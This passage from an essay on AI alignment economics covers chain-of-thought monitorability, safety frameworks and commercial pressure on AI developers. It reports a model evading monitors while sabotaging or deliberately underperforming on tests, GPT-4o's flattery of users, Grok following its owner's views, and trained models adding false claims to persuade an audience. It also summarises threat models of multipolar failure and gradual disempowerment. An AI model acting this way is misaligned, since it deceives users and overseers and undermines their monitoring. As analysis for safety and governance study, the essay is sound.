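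A developer that adopts such a design may get a stronger model, while most of the people an unnoticed failure would harm have no share in the developer's profits. This is another case of the hazard externality. Yet the appeal asked developers only to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. It set no minimum level of readability, and it allowed developers to trade some readability for better alignment.

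Measuring the readability of a model's chain of thought has become easy. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that any capable language model can use to grade whether a reader can follow another model's chain of thought and whether it contains the reasoning behind the answer. But only someone with access to the full chain of thought can run the test.

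Developers may also have damaged the safeguard by accident. OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that OpenAI had accidentally done so with some models, though not with GPT-5.5. Its researchers found no clear loss of readability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused him.

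Anthropic made the same kind of mistake repeatedly, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood thought readable reasoning was not a top priority for Anthropic, because the company's case for its models' safety relied little on it. Even a rule as simple as "do not grade the working" can be broken by accident in a large training process. An academic who proposed the rule could not have found these errors from outside the company.

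### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. It could escape detection when researchers told it to do badly on a test deliberately, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI had earlier described models' poor control over their own reasoning as reassuring, but that reassurance weakened within a few model generations.

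The cause is in dispute. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* recounts a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had developed Astra partly with a technique that makes models more capable but obscures their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, said this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 appeal, called the report "confused" but did not deny that OpenAI had used the technique. Korbak, by then at OpenAI, said the models had become harder to monitor because they were more intelligent, not because their architecture had changed. Without details of Astra's design, outsiders cannot tell who is right.

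OpenAI says preserving readable reasoning is still a core goal of its research. It also says it will not let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that the company does not define the limit. Without a definition, outsiders cannot check any claim by OpenAI to be within it.

OpenAI did spend money on safety for this release. It monitors all the work Astra does for outside users using software tools, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but the drop is harder to interpret because Astra is also better at avoiding monitors. Most of the evidence that it can avoid them comes from tests in which researchers told it to try.

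OpenAI knew about this safeguard, and its chief scientist had publicly asked developers to protect it, but the company still released a model that had less of it. If Korbak is right about the cause, OpenAI could have avoided this only by holding back a more intelligent model, which would have been a very high alignment tax.

### What academics can study

Academics can align a model much more easily than they can train one, because alignment takes far less computing power. A university with eight modern AI chips, each sustaining an assumed 0.4 petaflop/s, could run InstructGPT's reinforcement learning in 19 days but would need about three years to train GPT-3 from scratch. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and frontier models now need far more computing power.

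Open-weight models remove the need to train from scratch, but weights alone do not show how a model came to behave as it does. To study that, researchers need *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved after each stage of training. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), which compares the internal representations of models with those of people, reports that a shortage of checkpoints limits progress. The OLMo models were an exception, with checkpoints from four stages of training available for both the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models.

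The supply of such models has improved a little. *Represented but misread* (2026) covers six base models from four developers. For three of them (OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5), the researchers knew the training data and could follow the changes stage by stage. The Allen Institute trained OLMo 3 in one way for reasoning and in another for conversation, and also released a version that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, so researchers can compare training methods on the same base model.

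All six models are small, with between 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. DPO scaled from 6 billion parameters to the size of Meta's models, but a method for detecting deception might not. A small model may not be able to deceive well enough to test the method properly, and OpenAI's experience with Astra shows that a reassuring result for one generation of models can fail to hold for the next. Giving universities more computing power, as the proposed US research resource would, would not solve this problem, because academics would also need access to the weights and training records of the leading closed models, and companies decide who gets it.

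### Cheap methods and costly ones

Whether companies adopt a university's alignment method depends largely on how much they must give up to use it. DPO was public, easy to add to existing training and better than what it replaced, so companies adopted it within months without a new law or any change in their motives. Academics can make other safeguards more like DPO. For example, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* suggests studying whether AI monitors could understand reasoning that people cannot. If they could, developers would lose less safety by adopting designs that are hard for people to read.

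Some methods will remain costly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing a safeguard would earn a developer 10 and cause an expected harm of 30, of which the developer would bear 6. The developer would gain 4 by removing it, but society as a whole would lose 20. If courts made the developer pay for half of the harm, it would bear 15 and keep the safeguard.

Developers could instead agree among themselves to keep the safeguard. Inspection might be enough to sustain such an agreement in a coordination game, but a prisoner's dilemma would also require penalties. A law could also require the safeguard, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* says that being able to observe a model's behaviour is already critical under some regulatory regimes. All of these remedies work only if someone outside the company can tell whether the safeguard is still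 there.

Cheap alignment methods can also speed up the race. A method that makes models easier to use makes them easier to sell, and the extra revenue helps developers pay for larger models and attracts more competitors. In the Oxford race model, a lower alignment tax makes the race safer, but that model keeps the prize and the number of teams fixed, and RLHF probably changed both. A method that speeds up the race is worth having only if it reduces the danger more than other research would have in the time lost.

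That comparison is difficult for RLHF because developers might have made their models usable another way, and because Ouyang and colleagues regard RLHF as a building block for aligning much more capable systems. Safeguards with little commercial value, such as readable reasoning, are less likely to speed up the race, but companies have the least reason to adopt them voluntarily.

Even a free and perfect alignment method would not determine whose aims a system serves. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) separates three sources of misalignment: a badly specified objective, people's lack of information about what the system does, and conflict between the people it affects. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others. RLHF and DPO mainly address the objective, and readable reasoning addresses the lack of information.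 None of them resolves a conflict between a company and the people its product harms.

LaCroix concludes that technical design alone cannot solve alignment. This follows partly from his definition, which counts conflict between people as part of the problem. On a narrower definition, engineers could solve alignment without resolving that conflict. Korinek and Balwit reach a similar practical conclusion using the narrower concept of direct alignment. They argue that society would still have to enforce its existing norms on the companies that build and run AI systems, and write new norms for the systems.

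## 2017 to 2026: how a company's aims get into its AI

In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, two science fiction writers argued that companies already behaved like the badly aligned machines some people feared. Their comparison does not explain how a company's aims would get into a model, but there have since been several examples of this at AI developers.

### Companies as slow machines

Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, argued that technology executives stopped at nothing in running their own businesses, and so imagined that a superintelligent AI would do the same. Salon (2017) quoted his claim that they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

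In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk given in Leipzig the same month, Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He compared them to the *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them. Each company has an overt goal, such as making cars or selling insurance, but all share the implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because a company without revenue goes bust or a bigger one takes it over. Companies usually earn revenue by pursuing the overt goal, but sometimes they change their surroundings instead, as when car makers lobby for laws that favour cars over trams.

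In 2023 O'Reilly applied the comparison to AI governance. He argued that AI systems will inherit the objectives of the companies because those companies own and manage them. He also thought that companies resist oversight much as people fear an AI would. For example, Purdue Pharma persuaded regulators to limit their planned risk warnings for the opioid OxyContin. He wanted developers to train models to balance several goals, and companies to treat profit like petrol on a car journey, as necessary but not the purpose of the trip.

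People have drawn opposite conclusions from the comparison. Chiang used it to argue that runaway capitalism was the real danger, and Stross did not expect self-improving AI to arrive at all. Slate Star Codex's reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), accepted the likeness. Everyone at Facebook knows that people value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on this. If anything, the likeness makes fears about AI more plausible, because it shows that an organisation can understand what people want and still pursue something else. It does not show that the fears are absurd, any more than a fusion reactor's resemblance to a star shows that nobody can build the reactor.

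Others find the comparison between companies and AI comforting, since society has mostly kept companies under control and might do the same with AI. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, replied that companies are much weaker than the machines people worry about. A company can do a wider range of things than any one person because it combines many specialists, but it is not much better than its best people at a task it cannot divide up.

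Suppose, with invented numbers, that the quality of one person's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 15. If a team always picks its best idea, that idea averages about 123 for a team of 10, 138 for 100 people and 149 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. Even these averages are generous, because they depend on people thinking independently and managers recognising the best idea. When the program AlphaGo played a famous winning move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, expert commentators first thought it was a mistake, so a committee of experts would probably have rejected it.

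Companies are also slow to react, which gives governments time to respond. A general AI might be cleverer and faster than a company, so society's record of controlling companies is weak evidence of how well it would control a general AI. Miles set aside companies that use AI, which are the ones relevant here.

### Aligned with the company, or with everyone

An AI system can be aligned with its operator (direct alignment) without being aligned with everyone it affects (social alignment). Korinek and Balwit argue that social alignment depends on which group is considered. A system that wins customers from a rival company benefits its own company's workers, shareholders and suppliers but harms the rival's. Society allows that harm as long as the competition is lawful and benefits consumers, so the system can be aligned with both its company and society.

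Under this definition, a system is socially misaligned only if it makes choices that people generally agree are wrong, such as cheating customers with false claims. A company remains free to choose on contested questions. This makes social alignment easier to define, but it leaves out many of the choices by which a chatbot could slowly change what people believe or buy, because people do not generally agree about whether those choices are wrong.

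LaCroix distinguishes the people a system acts for, whom he calls shareholders, from the stakeholders it affects. The communities most affected by predictive policing software, for instance, have the least access to ways to correct it. The same is true of most ways a company influences its model.

### Training data and users' ratings

A developer first influences a model by choosing what it learns from. In June 2025 Elon Musk said that his company xAI would use its model Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and would then retrain Grok on the result. Under such a plan, the people who decide what counts as an error determine what the model is taught as true. xAI does not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the plan it carried out.

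After this first stage, developers reward a model for answers that people prefer, and the result depends on whose preferences they use. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which made it flatter users excessively. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

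OpenAI traced ChatGPT's flattery to several changes that had each looked useful. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

The release decision is at least as informative as the training error. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the model because the standard tests looked good and a trial with a small share of users suggested that they liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

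The update's flattery embarrassed OpenAI, which promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the update was partly a failure of direct alignment, because OpenAI had not correctly worked out what it wanted. But OpenAI did want users to like the product, and it measured that precisely while having no measure of flattery. A company can give its model a commercial aim in this way without anyone deciding to.

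### What the companies put in writing

Developers also write documents describing how their models should behave, and use them in training. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Both documents explain how a model should treat the interests of the company that made it.

The first Model Spec, from May 2024, listed "reflect well on OpenAI" among the model's objectives. Later versions replaced this with a goal of protecting the company from legal and reputational harm, so that it can keep operating. In the September 2025 version, OpenAI also told the model not to treat earning revenue for the company, or selling users more of its products, as an end in itself.

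Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, tells its model Claude to consider the legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's conduct could cause Anthropic. Beyond that, Claude should give the company's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people. If Claude would help a journalist with a critical story about another company, it should give the same help with one about Anthropic. The constitution also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

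Both documents allow the model to protect its maker from scandal but not to promote its maker's sales. They differ more on what the model should care about. OpenAI wants its model to follow ranked instructions and to use the benefit of humanity as a guide to interpreting them, not as a goal to pursue on its own initiative. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own and act on them, within limits that keep it under human oversight.

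Both approaches have weaknesses, because a model that follows instructions faithfully depends on the people who write them, and a model with its own values depends on the company having chosen good ones. Korinek and Balwit describe the second danger in a different setting. They write that a perfectly altruistic operator would solve the problem of social alignment, but an altruist who was wrong about what society wanted would become a dictator.

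Anthropic is unusually frank about its motives in its document. It says commercial success is central to its mission, though it does not want Claude to value that success for its own sake. It also says a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. These are the company's statements about itself, and they do not commit it to anything.

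Outsiders can test some of these promises. For example, they could ask a model to compare its maker's products with a rival's, swap the names, and count how often the verdict changes. But they cannot easily check what else the company rewarded in training. The companies can also rewrite the documents at any time, and neither document restricts which products the company builds around the model.

### Standing instructions

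A *system prompt* is text that the developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. A company can change it in minutes, without retraining the model. In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line, and one of its founders said that an employee had added it without permission. In May, another unauthorised change caused Grok to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI then began publishing its prompts.

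In July 2025, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. When the programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison found no instruction in the prompt to do this.

xAI's explanation was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. It also knew that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said and tried to match that. xAI then added an instruction that Grok's answers should come from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. If the explanation is right, nobody had told Grok to follow its owner. It had worked out who its owner was and treated that person's views as a guide.

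These cases became public because users can often get a model to reveal its prompt, and because Grok displayed its searches. A similar bias in the training data or the reward would be much harder to notice. The documented cases therefore probably make prompts look more important than they are, relative to the other ways a company influences its model.

### Advertising

How a company chooses to make money can affect its AI even if the model itself stays the same. Sam Altman said in 2024 that he saw advertising as a last resort for OpenAI. In January 2026 the company announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and the tests began in February with adults in the United States who used the free version or the cheapest subscription. OpenAI promised to keep advertisements separate from answers, not to let them influence answers, not to sell users' conversations to advertisers, and not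 to try to maximise the time people spent in ChatGPT.

Anthropic responded by promising to keep Claude free of advertisements, and it mocked the idea of ads in chatbots in its Super Bowl commercials. The promise cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earned most of its money from businesses.

Advertising can make an extra conversation profitable for an AI developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each conversation costs the developer 1 cent in computing. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee however much they talk, so one more conversation loses the developer 1 cent. If the developer can show an advertisement worth 3 cents, the same conversation earns it 2 cents. This gives the developer a reason to want more conversations, especially ones that lead to shopping.

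A financial reason to keep people talking may not affect a model's answers at first. But developers keep updating their models, and they compare versions partly by how users respond. If a version that keeps people talking also brings in more money, a company will find it harder to reject that version over a few testers' sense that something is off. OpenAI's promise not to maximise time spent addresses this problem, but whether OpenAI keeps it depends on how the company chooses between versions, which outsiders cannot see.

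### Training models to win an audience

Cases like these show that commercial pressure can influence a model, but not how strongly. El and Zou (2025) measured the effect in an experiment at Stanford University, reported in *Moloch's Bargain*. The title alludes to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander, who took the name of the god Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for races to the bottom (Language Log, *Moloch's bargain*).

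El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. For each subject, a model wrote two versions. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then chose between them, and each character explained its choice.

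One training method taught the model to imitate the version of each text that most of the audience had preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what each member of the audience had thought. The researchers then had the trained model compete with the untrained one on 1,024 new subjects. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked every text for false or harmful content.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's share of the audience's choices minus the 50% it would get in a tie.

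| Task | Model | Gain (percentage points) | Texts with the problem, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; encouraging harmful behaviour: 1.6% to 1.9% |
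| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; encouraging harmful behaviour: 1.0% to 1.4% |

Nearly every problem became more common after training, although the researchers had told the models to be truthful. In one case, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention it. In another, it reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. The exception was Llama on social media, which spread less disinformation than before.

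The paper's abstract gives more dramatic figures, but it sometimes pairs results from different training methods or models. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different methods. Llama's sales gain was 6.3 points with a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing under one method, and 5.9 points with a 14.0% rise under the other. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism. Qwen's gain with that method was 2.4 points. Only the social media figures come from the same model and method, with a 7.5-point gain, 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

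The percentages are also large partly because the starting rates were low. The 188.6% increase in disinformation was a rise from 17 of Qwen's 1,024 posts to about 49. This change is real, since GPT-4o gave very similar counts each time it repeated the check. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is much weaker evidence, because GPT-4o found the same rate before and after training in two of its three checks of the pitches.

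### Why honest training can produce false claims

The audience in this experiment chose the texts it preferred, and nobody rewarded a model for lying. False claims can still spread this way if they make a text slightly more appealing. Suppose that 2% of a model's pitches contain a false claim, and that such a pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. About 2.4% of the winning pitches then contain a false claim. If the developer trains the model to reproduce the winners, the share rises to about 11% after ten rounds of selection and training. This happens only if the audience cannot spot the false claims or does not mind them.

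Even so, deception probably accounted for little of the models' success. Training added false claims to about 0.3% of Llama's sales pitches. If those claims had turned every one of those pitches from an even chance of winning into a certain win, they would explain less than 0.2 of the 5.9 points Llama gained. By the same calculation, the extra disinformation in Qwen's posts could explain at most about 1.6 of its 7.5 points. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as a livelier style.

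This makes the bargain look less inevitable than its name suggests. A company could train a model to persuade, filter out the false claims and keep most of the benefit, so the alignment tax would be low. El and Zou suggest roughly this, using automatic checks during training, but warn that no set of checks would catch every kind of misbehaviour. The approach also depends on the company caring enough to check for false claims.

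The main limit on the findings is that the amount of harm depends heavily on the simulated audience judging the models. The researchers repeated the experiments with characters defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town, instead of by short biographies. The trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6%. Social media disinformation fell in three of the four cases and rose by 77% in the other.

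Only one test involved real people. They compared sales pitches by Llama before and after training, and chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This shows that persuasion learned from a simulation can work on people, but not that they would reward false claims, because real customers can check facts, return a product and leave a bad review. Some people would also probably disagree that populist language is a fault in a campaign statement.

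The experiment is also more about incentives than competition. During training, each model's drafts competed only with each other, so a monopolist that trained on its customers' choices would apply the same pressure. Competition between companies makes it harder for any one of them to forgo this training. If two sellers offered identical goods and only one had a trained model, a 5.9-point advantage would take about 12% of the other's customers.

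Developers can limit such training by their customers. When the researchers tried to train GPT-4o mini on election material through OpenAI's service, the system blocked the job. They found no similar block for sales or social media.

### Obedient AIs in competing companies

Some researchers argue that companies could cause a catastrophe even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described such a future in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In it, companies adopt AI assistants for their managers, then automate whole departments and finally the chief executive's job. The automated companies trade mainly with each other, faster than people can follow. Together they use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

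In Critch's story, if the people at one company slow it down, its competitors take its business. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that continues whichever companies or machines take part. The story extends the argument about selection among AI developers to the whole economy.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader risk, in which people lose influence without a sudden disaster. Economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after the people who used to fill them. The changes would also reinforce one another, since companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence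 governments that had stopped relying on workers' taxes.

The owners in Critch's story need oxygen too, so an AI that was really trying to help its owner would warn of the danger, and owners who believed the warning would want to stop. But an owner who stops alone loses the business and saves nobody. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, and they need a way to make and enforce agreements, which aligned AI systems might help them negotiate. The structural argument therefore depends less on the AIs' goals than on whether people can still make binding rules for everyone at once.

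### Customers, law and voters

Companies already face restraints on how they use AI, and the simplest is that customers leave. Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery helped end it within days. But customers do not always push for safety. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

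The law can address some of the harm that customers have no reason to punish. El and Zou point out that US law already prohibits deceptive sales practices, whether a person or an AI writes the pitch. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged, among other things, that the company had cut short GPT-4o's safety testing to launch before a rival Google product. OpenAI denied responsibility. Such lawsuits can penalize a company for rushing, but only after the harm has happened.

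Korinek and Balwit add that governments can ban the most harmful uses, tax those that do moderate harm, and require companies to assess a system's effects in advance, as they do for a new airport or pipeline. Voters can demand these measures, and the structural argument does not show that they would stop. People would keep their votes, and many would own shares in the automated companies through their pensions. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose influence but does not estimate how fast. Companies and governments still depend on human workers for most of what they do.

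Automation could weaken one restraint on companies. Korinek and Balwit observe that a company responds to social disapproval only through the people who work for it. Employees can refuse an order, leak a document or resign. Replacing them with obedient AI systems would remove that check and deprive regulators of many of their witnesses.

Automation can also make a company's conduct easier to inspect. Korinek and Balwit give the example of lending, where it was hard to prove that an individual loan officer was biased. An inspector can give an algorithm thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's race and compare the decisions. This is one reason they want rules that apply to AI systems themselves. Inspectors could test a general AI in a similar way, but only if the law gave them access to the version the company actually uses.

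## 2023 to early 2026: safety pledges that depend on what rivals do

For most of the period after 2022, AI developers wrote their own safety rules because legislators moved slowly. California passed its first law on frontier AI almost three years after ChatGPT came out. The companies' rules are useful evidence of competitive pressure because they are public and dated, and some revisions refer directly to rivals.

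### ChatGPT and the pause letter

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported that Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks, and in January 2023 that the company planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products. In February, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google "dance". The chatbot insulted and threatened some early users, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations but kept the product running.

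On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had incorporated his own AI company that month. The signatories wanted a pause that covered every important developer and that outsiders could verify, and they asked governments to impose one if the developers would not agree.

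No major developer paused. This is weak evidence that competition kept them from pausing, because many people at these companies did not think the next models would be dangerous. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

If that was true, OpenAI could have signed without stopping any work on GPT-5. But the letter still allowed rivals to train models as powerful as GPT-4, so a pause would have helped them catch up. In the Oxford race model, a leader with a smaller lead must be less cautious to stay ahead.

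### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for which safeguards each level of AI capability requires. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund).

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people could already do using search engines and textbooks. It would also reach level 3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks an AI would have to do to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe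 as an AI model directly causing harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Before training a Level 3 model, Anthropic had to have security strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal it. Before release, leading experts had to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model. If these safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release.

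A pause works only if the company notices the danger in time. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its *effective compute* grew fourfold, a measure that counts better training methods as well as additional computing power. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model would just miss triggering the warning at one test and grow fourfold before the next, when it would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

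The tests were less exact than this arithmetic. In a review after the first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the company finished one round of testing three days late. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the maximum interval between rounds from three months to six.

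Anthropic had also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

### Clauses about rivals

In a footnote to the first policy, Anthropic said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable to release one of its own, because that reasoning could lead to a "race to the bottom". Later frameworks treated rivals differently.

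| Framework | Date | What changes if a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | September 2023 | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | October 2024 | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards |
| OpenAI, updated framework | April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, under four conditions |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic has no general duty to pause |

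Anthropic's 2024 exception was also in a footnote. It applied if a rival had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that any extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The exception made Anthropic's promise to pause conditional 16 months before the company publicly dropped the promise.

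OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models with High capability, and during development too for models with Critical capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective.

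OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes among frontier developers. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to it, and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch judged the new framework clearly better than the old one, partly because it covered the risk of misaligned models inside the company. But AI Lab Watch thought the framework was not much of a commitment, because it did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

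Each company can be correct that it adds little risk, but the result can still be bad if they all act on that argument. Suppose the first careless release creates a 5% chance of disaster and each later one adds 1 percentage point. Four more companies can each truthfully say that they add little risk, but together they raise it to 9%. OpenAI's conditions limit this problem without removing it. If every developer adopted them, safeguards could fall almost to the level of the least careful company, but no lower.

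### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that the developer of a sufficiently dangerous model make a strong argument that the model will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic kept its existing level 3 safeguards, but it no longer promises to stop if it cannot make that argument.

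It still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a very capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make the argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the reason for the change. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, it also gave Business Insider "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons.

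In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave more reasons. Its tests could no longer show that the risk of a model helping to make biological weapons was low, but they could not show that it was high either. The political climate had turned against regulation. A single company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. The think tank RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable government hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

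Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, write that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Anthropic's models were already close to one threshold before the change. On 10 February 2026, two weeks earlier, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers, but that ruling this out was becoming harder. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels.

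In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced this threshold with a much higher one, which a model reaches if it can compress two years of AI progress into one. By Anthropic's 2025 estimate, that meant effective compute growing about 1,000-fold in a year, compared with the usual 35-fold. Anthropic may have made the change because nobody could apply the old threshold with confidence, or because complying with it was about to become burdensome.

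In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but warmed to it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

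The new policy also added some checks. Anthropic must publish a risk report on its models every three to six months. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review. But Anthropic still sets most of its own goals and grades its own progress.

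Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is that competition prevents any company from being careful alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* had already made a similar complaint, that Anthropic's chief executive was warning that very powerful AI might be one or two years away while asking only for laws that made developers disclose more.

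Amodei later asked for more regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, saying that the risks had earlier been too unclear for good detailed rules. He now wants outside experts to test the most powerful models and the government to be able to block the release of any that pose unacceptable risks. This is consistent with Anthropic's explanation for dropping the pause, since a law would also bind its rivals.

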